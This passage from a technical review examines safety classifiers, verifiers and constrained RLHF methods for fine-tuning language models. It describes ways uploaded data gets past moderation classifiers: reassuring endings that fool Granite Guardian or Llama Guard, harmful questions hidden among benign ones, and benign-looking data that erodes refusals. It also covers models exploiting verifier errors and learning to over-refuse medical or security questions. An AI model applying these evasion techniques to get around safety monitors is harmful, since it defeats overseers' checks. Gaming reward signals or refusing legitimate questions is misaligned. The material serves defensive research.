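Research on verifiers, which check whether an answer is correct, supports the distinction. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a loop in which a small model trains on its own outputs that a verifier accepts, while a larger model replaces the rest. The training signal depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so the loop removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers, finds that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can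 learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger either erode accuracy gradually or stay bounded.

The miss rate can also change as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If a provider measures $m$ only once, on a fixed test set, that estimate may therefore be too low later in training.

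A badly damaged model is a hard case even for a good classifier. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to work out what share of the solutions accepted by a verifier are wrong. In the notation used here, and without false alarms, the harmful share of the accepted answers is

$$\frac{h\,m}{(1-h)+h\,m}.$$

For the small Llama model damaged by PureBad, $h$ is about 97% on AdvBench prompts, so a classifier that missed 3% of its harmful answers would leave about half of the accepted answers harmful. At a miss rate of 18%, about 85% of the accepted answers would be harmful. Drawing more answers per prompt does not change these shares, but it brings in more prompts on which the model almost never gives a good answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes heavy sampling as a "probability amplifier" for solutions that a smaller sample would leave out.

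### What leaked examples do to data filtering

Data filtering runs once, so no later round can remove what the classifier misses. The damage depends on how many harmful examples get through and what they contain. *Shape it Up!* measured this on PureBad. According to *Safe LoRA* (2024), that dataset contains 100 examples, so each percentage point in the miss rate is one leaked example.

The experiments also tested two reassuring endings that a malicious user might add to harmful answers, one designed to mislead Granite Guardian and the other to mislead Llama Guard.

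| Classifier | Uploaded answers | Leaked examples | AdvBench safety | HEx-PHI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | As in PureBad | 3 | 79.23 | 56.36 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | As in PureBad | 18 | 56.35 | 40.61 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | Reassuring ending | 22 | 26.92 | 19.09 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | Reassuring ending | 34 | 14.81 | 3.63 |
| None | As in PureBad | 100 | 3.27 | 4.85 |

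The first few leaks had the largest effect per leak. The first three lowered the AdvBench score by 11 points, or nearly four each, and the next 15 lowered it by another 23, or about 1.5 each. With 34 leaks, the HEx-PHI score was no better than with no filter.

The number of leaks does not fully explain the AdvBench scores. For Llama Guard, the reassuring ending added only four leaks but cut the score by more than half. The examples that leaked with the ending may have been more damaging, or the ending itself may have changed what the model learned. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

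The test also overstates the effect of each leaked example, because the training set contained only leaked examples, so more leaks meant more training steps. With the paper's batch size of four on a single device, ten passes would take 10 steps over 3 examples and 90 steps over 34. In a real upload, the harmless examples would keep the number of steps roughly constant, and the harmful share $p$ would matter as well as $m$.

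Each ending worked best against the family of classifiers it was written for. The one that raised Granite Guardian-3.1-2B's miss rate from 3% to 34% left Llama Guard-3-8B's almost unchanged, moving it from 18% to 19%. A provider could run both classifiers and drop any example that either one flags. The combined miss rate could then be no higher than the lower of the two, which was 19% for one ending and 16% for the other. That is clearly better than 34%, but about as many examples could still get through as had lowered the AdvBench score to 56.35. The provider would also get false alarms from both classifiers, and a user who knew about both could look for an ending that misled both.

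### Misses that no threshold cures

A classifier usually produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which an example counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful examples but also flags more harmless ones. Lowering it only helps if harmful examples tend to score higher than harmless ones.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, studied uploaded training examples that combine ordinary questions with a harmful one and include an answer to each. Two classifiers, Granite Guardian-3.0-8B and Google's ShieldGemma-9B, blocked far fewer of these mixed examples than of the harmful pairs alone. Most of the text in a mixed example is harmless and may be what a legitimate customer would upload, so a threshold low enough to catch these examples would tend to catch ordinary ones too.

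An and colleagues trained models on examples that each combined a school mathematics question with a harmful question. Llama-2-7B-Chat then complied with 42.2% of the harmful test prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 81.2% and Gemma-3-4B-IT with 91.5%. The training used every mixed example, so these figures show the damage if all the mixed examples pass a filter.

A second version of the data also contained refusals of plain harmful requests. The Llama model trained on this version complied with 1.8% of such requests when they were sent alone, but with 85.5% when a mathematics question accompanied them. A provider that tested the model only with plain harmful requests would have judged it safe.

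#### Catching what the model already refuses

For self-sampled rejection, the relevant miss rate is the one on harmful answers the model gives, since no others reach the filter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that a standard benchmark can badly understate this rate. Starting from 647 harmful requests, it compared indirect, direct and blunt wordings with the same intent. Given eight attempts at each version, Google's Gemma-4-31B answered at least once for 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

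The classifiers responded to wording in the opposite way. Karne set each one to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of all the direct requests, but 65% of the 71 that Gemma answered, where a miss mattered. It missed 96% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four classifiers that read only text, missed 45% of them.

Neither loosening the thresholds nor combining monitors closed the gap. When Karne loosened the thresholds until the classifiers flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, they still passed more than a third of the requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. He also tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, including some that read the model's internal representations, and flagged a request whenever either monitor in a pair did. At the same total false-alarm rate of 1%, no pair beat the best single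 monitor.

His explanation is that both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they fail on the same requests. To test this, he left the text of the requests unchanged but altered the internal representations of one classifier, Qwen3Guard, as if the wording were blunter. The classifier then flagged all of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%.

These monitors classified only the request. A classifier in rejection sampling also takes the answer as input, which may be clearly harmful even when the request is polite, so its miss rate could be lower. This difference probably matters less for data filtering, since SFT changes a model little when the model would already have given a similar answer.

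#### Training examples without any harm

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built harmless training data that weakens refusals more than ordinary benign data does. They rewrote harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model tended to refuse them, but kept the original harmless answers. They used one classifier, WildGuard, to remove any pair that looked harmful, and a second, Llama Guard, flagged 0.0% of the finished set.

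SFT on these pairs taught the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and this carried over to harmful requests. On a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help with a harmful request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 2.82 on AdvBench after this training. It averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared four versions of the instructions. The model initially refused these 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time, and its scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. Each score comes from a single training run, but the order fits the explanation that the damage depends on how much refusing the model has to unlearn. The effect was much weaker when the model could learn to ignore a predictable surface feature of the prompts instead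 of becoming more willing to answer in general.

A provider could look for such data by running its own model on the uploaded prompts and counting how often the model refuses a prompt that the upload answers. However, honest customers also upload such data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model because it refuses reasonable questions about overdoses.

### False alarms as lost data

Scattered false alarms do little harm in self-sampled rejection, because the model can usually write another acceptable answer to the same prompt. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested a similar case with a model trained on its own verified computer programs. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs for every problem changed the success rate on new problems by 0.03 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Accepting wrong programs at a 25% rate lowered it by 1.58 points.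 The paper limits its finding that wrong acceptances do more harm than false alarms to training on a fixed set of accepted samples. In reinforcement learning, a false alarm would penalise the model for a correct program.

False alarms are more serious when they consistently fall on the same kind of answer. Suppose a model gives the dose in half of its answers to a question about a medicine and declines in the other half, and the classifier wrongly rejects 60% of the answers that give the dose. One round of self-sampled rejection lowers the share of answers that give the dose from 50% to 29%, and a second round lowers it to 14% if the classifier's error rate stays the same. Rejection reduces the odds of a useful answer in the same way that it reduces the odds of a harmful one, so the model learns to be unhelpful.

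A model can also learn to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier for reinforcement learning rejected every answer written in English, including correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. According to the same paper, if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, training on that subject can achieve nothing, because no answer earns a reward.

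Data filtering is more vulnerable because a customer's examples are not interchangeable. Suppose a security company uploads 1,000 harmless examples, of which 300 explain how attacks work, and the classifier flags 30% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is 9.7%, but 90 of the 97 lost examples explain attacks, which is what the company most needed the model to learn. A medical upload could lose its examples on poisons, self-harm or drug doses in the same way.

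Karne's attempts to repair a classifier show how hard it is to reduce misses without adding false alarms of this kind. After he fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on his harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 24%, but it now also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in three wordings to the training data reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

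The repaired classifier still flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts containing a word associated with harm, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before any fine-tuning. Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data barely helped. It also erased all the improvement in detecting harmful requests from benchmarks the classifier had not trained on, because many of the safe prompts used the same indirect style as disguised attacks. A more careful mixture of training data, with a penalty for changing the classifier's labels on harmless text, halved the false alarm rate to 4.8%. The test had only 250 harmless prompts of this kind, all for general use, so it does not measure the rate on a security company's or a hospital's data.

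### Weighting tokens by how safe the response looks so far

Both kinds of error are costly because the filter keeps or drops a whole example. The method proposed in *Shape it Up!* instead uses the classifier to decide how much the model should learn from each part of a response. It gives the classifier the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of the response, and computes

$$V_t=\sigma\big(\ell_t^{\text{safe}}-\ell_t^{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

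where $\ell_t^{\text{safe}}$ and $\ell_t^{\text{unsafe}}$ are the classifier's raw scores for the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", and $\sigma$ is the function that turned reward gaps into probabilities earlier. The paper calls $V_t$ the STAR score, for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. It is close to 1 while the response looks safe and falls towards 0 when it turns harmful.

To save computation, the method scores a response once per chunk of five tokens. Scoring 100 PureBad examples took 0.43 minutes on eight GPUs with chunks of five tokens, compared with 1.92 minutes for token-by-token scoring. The training loss then mixes imitation of the user's response with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

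$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k\sum_{t\in\text{chunk }k}\Big[V_k\,\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)+(1-V_k)\,\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big].$$

Here $V_k$ is the score at the end of chunk $k$, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two models' predictions for token $t$. The constant $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, set to 0.5 in most experiments, is unrelated to the multiplier in Safe-RLHF. If a chunk scores 0.95, imitation gets a weight of 0.95 and the penalty a weight of 0.025. If it scores 0.05, the weights are 0.05 and 0.475, so the model changes little.

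The experimenters trained the small Llama model on PureBad with this loss and four different classifiers:

| Classifier | Misses on PureBad | AdvBench, filtering | AdvBench, token weighting | HEx-PHI, token weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 79.23 | 89.42 | 72.12 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | not reported | 85.58 | 72.12 |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | not reported | 87.88 | 69.09 |
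| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 56.35 | 90.19 | 75.45 |

*Shape it Up!* states that the trained model's safety correlates with the classifier's miss rate, but the table does not show this. The classifier with the highest miss rate gave the best result, matching the released model's scores on both tests. The paper also reports that filtering lost 22.88 points under a higher miss rate, while its own method, token weighting, lost only 3.84. However, the 3.84-point drop is the gap between the two Granite models, which both have a 3% miss rate. The classifier change that lowered filtering's score by 22.88 points raised token weighting's score by 0.77.

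This is probably because token weighting uses more of the classifier's information than an accept-or-reject decision does. If a filter accepts a response with a final score of 0.55, the model trains on all of it equally. Token weighting would give none of that response full weight, and might give very little to an earlier passage that scored 0.1.

Token weighting also worked against the reassuring endings. On harmful answers with such an ending, the score stays near zero until the ending begins, so the model learns little besides the ending. The model's AdvBench score was 84.62, compared with 14.81 for filtering. The method also worked against a harmless-sounding opening, with an AdvBench score of 91.92. But the experimenters designed the endings to change the verdict on a complete response. A user who knew how token weighting worked would try to keep the score high throughout the response,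 which these tests do not cover.

#### What the theorem proves

*Shape it Up!* supports the method with a theorem. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(\pi)$ be the share of a model's answers that are harmful, and let $\varepsilon$ be the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, averaged over prompts. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_\theta)\le\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}+\delta,$$

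where $\delta$ is the highest probability with which the classifier passes any harmful chunk. The paper presents $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ as the effect of drift and $\delta$ as the effect of the classifier's misses.

The inequality is true, but the last term adds nothing. Lemma 4 in the paper's own proof already shows that

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_\theta)\le\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

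This follows from Pinsker's inequality and holds for any trained model, whether or not its training used a classifier. Because $\delta$ is never negative, adding it only loosens the bound. If the classifier passed every harmful chunk, $\delta$ would be 1 and the theorem would rule out nothing, while Lemma 4 would be as strong as before.

Classifier error must therefore act through $\varepsilon$. When the classifier gives a harmful chunk a high score, the loss trains the model to imitate that chunk and reduces the penalty to almost zero, so the model drifts. An informative theorem would bound the drift for a given miss rate.

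Lemma 2 tries to limit the drift, with the bound

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\tau_{\min}},$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest value of $1-V_k$ over the chunks. A single chunk with a score of 0.99 makes $\tau_{\min}$ at most 0.01, and the bound is then at least 200 times the average loss. Answers to GSM8K's mathematics problems score near 1 throughout, so the bound is loose on ordinary data as well as on harm that the classifier misses.

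The proof of Lemma 2 also treats two different averages as the same. The training loss averages divergence over the responses the user uploaded, whereas $\varepsilon$ averages it over responses the trained model generates. A model can stay close to the reference on the uploaded responses and still diverge from it on the responses it generates.

According to the paper, a larger $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ also tightens the bound by reducing drift. In its experiment on mathematics data with a small share of harmful examples, however, raising $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the AdvBench score from 95.00 to 82.12, so the case for the method rests on its measured results.

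### Finding harmful tokens by comparing models

Other researchers replace the safety classifier with reference models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, train one copy of the model on harmful data and another on good examples of the customer's kind of task. Their method, TOSS, scores each token in the upload by

$$S_t=\log P_{\text{harm}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log P_{\text{task}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

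If the harmful copy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the task copy gives it 0.05, the token scores $\log 10$, or about 2.3. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the upload together and leaves the highest-scoring 10% out of the SFT loss. Those tokens stay in the context, but the model is not trained to produce them.

The training data combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. On HEx-PHI, it preferred Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers 87.5% of the time when the model was trained with TOSS and 68.8% when it was trained with SEAL, which drops whole examples. On the ordinary task, the figures were 68.4% for TOSS and 57.4% for SEAL. These are rates of preference over a damaged model, so they do not measure how often the answers were safe.

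The set-up also favoured TOSS. Every method discarded 10% of the data, but about 20% of the examples were harmful, so even a perfect filter for whole examples would have left nearly half of the harmful ones in. A method that masks tokens can spread the same 10% across all the harmful examples and remove the most damaging part of each.

In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches more evenly. They point out that a risk score from one model may not hold for another. In their example, a lesson on gaining higher access rights to a computer might be classed as harmless technical help by a Llama model, yet make a Qwen model more likely to comply with harmful requests. DataShield therefore averages over three source models. In each, it finds the main directions of the internal representations of safe answers and, separately, of unsafe answers. It classes an example as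 risky if its representation lies more along the unsafe directions than the safe ones.

DataShield can either drop the riskiest 20% of examples or mask the riskiest 20% of text segments. For segments, it scores the increase in risk at each point instead of the level, because a model's representation of a harmless sentence still reflects the harmful one before it. In one comparison, scoring the increase instead of the level reduced the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 14.1% to 9.4%.

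Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four other models on two general instruction datasets not meant to be harmful. Averaged across the models, datasets and two safety tests, 48.0% of answers were harmful after plain SFT, 15.1% when DataShield dropped whole examples, and 14.9% when it masked segments. The average general usefulness score was 68.1% with plain SFT, 67.7% with dropping and 67.2% with masking. Masking was therefore barely safer than dropping and preserved slightly less usefulness, which counts against the claim that dropping whole examples necessarily wastes valuable data. Masking may still be worthwhile when users deliberately mix harmful and useful text.

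TOSS did poorly in this comparison, with 43.8% harmful answers. Its masks depend on one model's tokenizer, and the experimenters had applied them to models with different tokenizers. When they let TOSS use the model being trained, its average rate of harmful answers on one of the two datasets fell from 44.9% to 25.4%, compared with 15.6% for DataShield's masking.

An and colleagues designed their defence, Dual-Reference SFT, for harmful questions hidden among ordinary ones. It also compares two models, the original safety-trained one and a copy whose safety they have removed. If these give a token the probabilities $\pi_p$ and $\pi_n$, the weight on learning that token is approximately

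$$2\min\!\left(\tfrac12,\;\frac{\pi_p}{\pi_p+\pi_n}\right).$$

The model learns normally from a token when both reference models assign it the same probability. If the unsafe copy assigns it nine times the probability that the other reference does, the token's weight drops to 0.2.

On the mixed mathematics examples, this defence reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance with harmful test prompts from 42.2% to 1.3%, while mathematics accuracy fell slightly, from 40.6% to 38.1%. Deep Token, which protects the first few tokens of a response, left compliance at 20.3% because the harmful answer no longer comes first. Results for other models were much weaker. Compliance was still 33.3% for Qwen and 42.0% for Gemma, and it was 75.4% for Gemma when the ordinary task was summarising conversations.

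Reference models can also miss some harms systematically. An and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker uses a category of harm absent from the data used to train the unsafe copy, the two reference models may score the harmful tokens similarly, and the fine-tuned model will then learn those tokens like any others. Li and colleagues trained their harmful copy on only some categories, including crime, violence, abuse and offensive queries, so TOSS may have the same weakness for other kinds of harm.

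## Cost-model error and the average limit in Safe-RLHF

Safe-RLHF limits only the average cost of a model's answers, so the model can still give harmful answers even when the cost model scores every answer correctly. Training can also make a harmful answer common if the cost model wrongly scores it as harmless and the reward model scores it highly.

### How very safe answers pay for harmful ones

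Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 with a cost of −2 and 10 with a cost of +10. The average cost is −0.8, which meets a limit of 0, although one answer in ten is harmful.

If harmless answers have a cost of $-a$ and harmful ones a cost of $b$, a limit of 0 on the average cost allows a harmful share of up to $a/(a+b)$. In the example, that is 2/12, or 17%. If training then lowered the cost of the harmless answers to −12, perhaps by making refusals more emphatic, the allowed share would rise to 55% even if the harmful answers did not change. Tightening the limit to −1 would cut the allowed share from 17% to 8% in the first case, but only from 55% to 50% in the second.

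Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". They used Safe-RLHF to train Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. The training made it no safer. In a further comparison, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch still had a positive cost in the last steps of Safe-RLHF training, but only a few did with the method Peng and colleagues proposed. They chose the prompts to expose the problem, so a third is not a typical rate. They judged harm by the cost model's scores, so its errors cannot explain the result.

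The remaining harm is likely to be on the prompts where a harmful answer is most useful. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every prompt, so at the optimum a harmful answer is more likely than in the reference model wherever its reward advantage exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra cost. In the small run earlier, $\lambda$ settled at about 1.05 and the harmful answer's cost was 4 higher than the refusal's, so the penalty was about 4.2. Its reward advantage was only 2, so training made it rarer. On another prompt, a harmful answer with the same extra cost and a reward advantage of 6 would become more common.

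### Counting only the harmful answers

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$. A harmless answer then counts as zero however safe it is, so it cannot offset a harmful one. In the example of 100 answers, the average rectified cost is 1.0, which is above the limit of 0. Rectified costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, which makes a limit of 0 on the average equivalent to a limit of 0 on every answer.

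In each training step, RePO sorts the sampled answers by the sign of their cost. It trains on the harmless ones for helpfulness alone and on the harmful ones for a combination of reward and cost. The weight on cost, $\lambda$, can only rise, up to a cap of 15 in the Alpaca runs. Safe-RLHF lowers $\lambda$ when the average cost is below the limit, but RePO's rectified average counts negative costs as zero, so it can never fall below the limit.

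Peng and colleagues tested the method on two starting models. They scored one set of test answers with the cost model used in training, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge answers to mostly different prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe-RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
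| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe-RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe-RLHF had an average cost almost seven points below the limit, yet 23% of its answers had a positive cost. Its low-cost answers offset these in the average. RePO cut the share of positive-cost answers to 9% and also scored higher for helpfulness.

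RePO and Safe-RLHF differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of that cost alone. On the Llama model, they gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe-RLHF's and multiplied its reward term by 0.05. On Alpaca, they compared RePO with a published Safe-RLHF model trained by another group. The results are therefore stronger evidence for RePO as a whole than for the rectified cost.

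A possible drawback of rectifying the cost is that an answer with a cost of −0.1 is penalised no more than one with a cost of −10, so training does not encourage a margin for errors near the boundary. A stricter threshold, such as counting every cost above −3, would restore that margin.

#### A limit on the share of bad cases

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a limit on the average loss still allows large losses on some examples, even when no loss is negative. Let $Z \ge 0$ be the safety lost on an example, and let its average be at most $\mu$. Their Proposition 2.1 states that a share $q$ of the examples can still lose more than a threshold $b$, provided that $qb<\mu$. The proof gives that share a loss slightly above $b$ and every other example a loss of zero. For instance, if the average loss may be at most 0.05 and a loss above 0.5 is unacceptable, just under 10% of the examples can have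 unacceptable losses.

If a quantity is never negative and its average is at most $\mu$, the share of values at or above $b > 0$ is at most $\mu/b$ by Markov's inequality. Safe-RLHF's limit on average cost does not give this protection because its costs can be negative.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share directly. They allow 5% of their safe question-and-answer pairs to lose more than 0.1 in log-probability. Whether a pair exceeds the threshold is a yes-or-no matter, which gives the training no slope to follow, so they replace it with a ramp that is never lower. If $\Delta_i$ is the loss on pair $i$, the ramp at their settings is $\max(1+10(\Delta_i-0.1),\,0)$, which simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i,\,0)$. The constraint that they actually enforce is

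$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,\,0)\le 0.005.$$

This limit applies to a rectified average, as in RePO. It keeps the share of bad cases below 5% because $0.005/0.1=0.05$.

With half of the fine-tuning data harmful, the method held the smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful answers near its starting level. It also kept the larger Qwen-3.5-9B's rate near its starting level, but was less effective on that model's worst answers. Qwen-3.5-9B answered 54.6% of the harmful test prompts harmfully before fine-tuning, 67.0% after plain SFT on the film-review mixture and 53.9% with the constraint. A classifier also estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The 90th percentile of those probabilities rose from 0.781 before fine-tuning to 0.898 after plain SFT and 0.836 with the constraint, so the constraint prevented only about half of the increase.

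Safe LoRA did slightly better on that task in both measures of harm and in accuracy. On the mathematics mixture, the constrained 9B model gave harmful answers 54.8% of the time and solved 32.5% of the problems, compared with 68.1% and 30.0% after plain SFT. The main comparison did not include the same method with an ordinary average limit, so the experiments do not isolate the benefit of limiting the share rather than the average.

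Entesari and Fazlyab's argument about averages carries over to Safe-RLHF, but their numbers, which come from supervised training, do not.

#### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They line up the costs of the trained model's answers and of the reference model's answers from lowest to highest, and compare them rank by rank. If $Q_\theta(q)$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ are the costs at rank $q$, from 0 to 1, the constraint is

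$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The trained model is meant to have lower costs at every rank, but the formula adds up the improvements and ignores ranks where the trained model got worse. Suppose every answer of the reference model costs 0, and the trained model is the one with 90 answers at −2 and 10 at +10. The improvements average 1.8 over the 100 answers, so the model passes for any $\kappa$ up to 1.8 although it has become harmful one time in ten.

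A second version of the method reduces this problem by giving more weight to the ranks with the highest costs. The paper reports that its models were more harmless than Safe-RLHF's on BeaverTails and HarmBench, with competitive helpfulness. The method may therefore work better in practice than its constraint can guarantee.

### Repairs that keep the average

Two other proposals make the average limit more reliable but still allow compensation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* deals with the uncertainty of estimating an average from a sample. During training, it adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their average before comparing the total with the limit. After training, it tests the model on prompts held back for the purpose and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

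$$U=\bar C+\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,S}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the average and standard deviation of the $n$ test costs, and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no model. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most $\delta$, assuming that sample averages are normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

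The model with 90 answers at −2 and 10 at +10 would pass this test. Its costs have a standard deviation of 3.6, so with 100 test answers and $\delta=0.1$ the upper bound is about −0.33. More test answers would move the bound closer to −0.8, giving stronger evidence that the average is below zero, but the model would still pass with a tenth of its answers at +10.

Another weakness of the experiments is that the cost model learned only from rankings, without the classification terms that fix the meaning of zero. A different choice of zero could therefore change which models pass.

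In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and $\delta=0.1$, the new method never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur about 4% of the time. In a second experiment with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, ordinary Safe-RLHF missed the two strictest and the new method met all five, in one run each. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more harmless than Safe-RLHF's in 46 of 100 comparisons and less harmless in 29.

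Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. Let $J_R$ be the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost and $d$ the limit. Training maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\max(J_C-d,\,0),$$

so the penalty applies only while the average is above the limit. If no reward is larger in size than $R_{\max}$, their theorem states that $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the optimum within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. When rewards can be negative, the required $\lambda$ is actually twice as large. Breaking the limit could then raise the average reward by up to $2R_{\max}$, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

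This formula resembles the rectified cost in RePO, but it takes the average before setting negative values to zero. The model with an average cost of −0.8 therefore receives no penalty. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample.

The cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, which reduces how much refusals can offset harmful answers in the average. A refusal can score no lower than 0, so it cannot offset a harmful answer with a large negative score. If refusals score 0, harmful answers score 0.95 and the limit on the average is 0.1, at most 10.5% of the answers can be harmful.

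In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model had a win rate of 59.5% over Safe-RLHF for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), 106 of its answers were classified as safe, compared with 22 of Safe-RLHF's. However, Pandit and colleagues classified these answers using their own cost model, which they had also used in training. They also changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the results do not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

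### When the judge errs at random

The effect of cost-model errors is easiest to see in an idealised version of Safe-RLHF, where the cost model only flags answers as harmful or not, and training keeps the share of flagged answers at or below $d$. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers. The cost model flags a fraction $1-m$ of these and a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones. If the errors are random, the limit requires

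$$(1-m)\,h+f\,(1-h)\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h\le\frac{d-f}{1-m-f},$$

provided that $m+f$ is less than 1. With a limit of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a miss rate of 3% allows 1.04% true harm. Raising the miss rate to 18% allows 1.23%, and even a judge that misses half of the harmful answers allows only 2.04%. Training continues until the harm that the judge catches is rare, and if the misses are random, the harm it misses becomes rare as well.

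Reducing misses therefore helps little in this model, but a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect. If $f$ rises from 1% to 1.9%, the true harm allowed at a 3% miss rate falls from 1.04% to 0.11%, a far stricter limit than the developer intended.

The denominator, $1-m-f$, also measures how much the judge's average verdict changes when a harmful answer replaces a harmless one. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this factor scales the learning signal when a verifier's errors are random. Safe-RLHF can partly make up for a weak signal because $\lambda$ keeps rising until the limit is met. When the factor is 0.81, multiplying $\lambda$ by about 1.23 gives the same average penalty as a perfect judge would with the original $\lambda$.

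Experiments on code and mathematics broadly support this prediction. In these tasks, a verifier that accepts a wrong answer makes the same kind of error as a safety classifier that misses harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to unit test results during reinforcement learning. The peak score was 0.892 when 5% of correct programs were rejected and 5% of wrong ones were accepted, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.851 when both were 40%.

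At 50%, where a program's verdict carries no information, the peak was still 0.781. That score presumably reflects what the model could already do and a separate penalty for bad formatting. Nearly all the settings were run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compared the two kinds of error at a factor of 0.3. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the trained model scored 20.8 with a clean verifier, 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs, and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Tolerance also varies between models. In another experiment from the synthesis, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on a mathematics test without flipped rewards and 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

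### False alarms above the limit

If the false-alarm rate $f$ is higher than the limit $d$, no model can meet the limit by avoiding harm. With $f$ at 3% and $d$ at 2%, even a harmless model exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps rising and training gives helpfulness less and less weight.

The risk of a false alarm depends on the content of the response. The cost model will usually give a plain refusal a lower score than a useful answer about medicine doses or computer security, so the model being trained can lower its average cost by refusing such questions. If false alarms were completely random, refusing would not help, since the cost model would flag refusals just as often.

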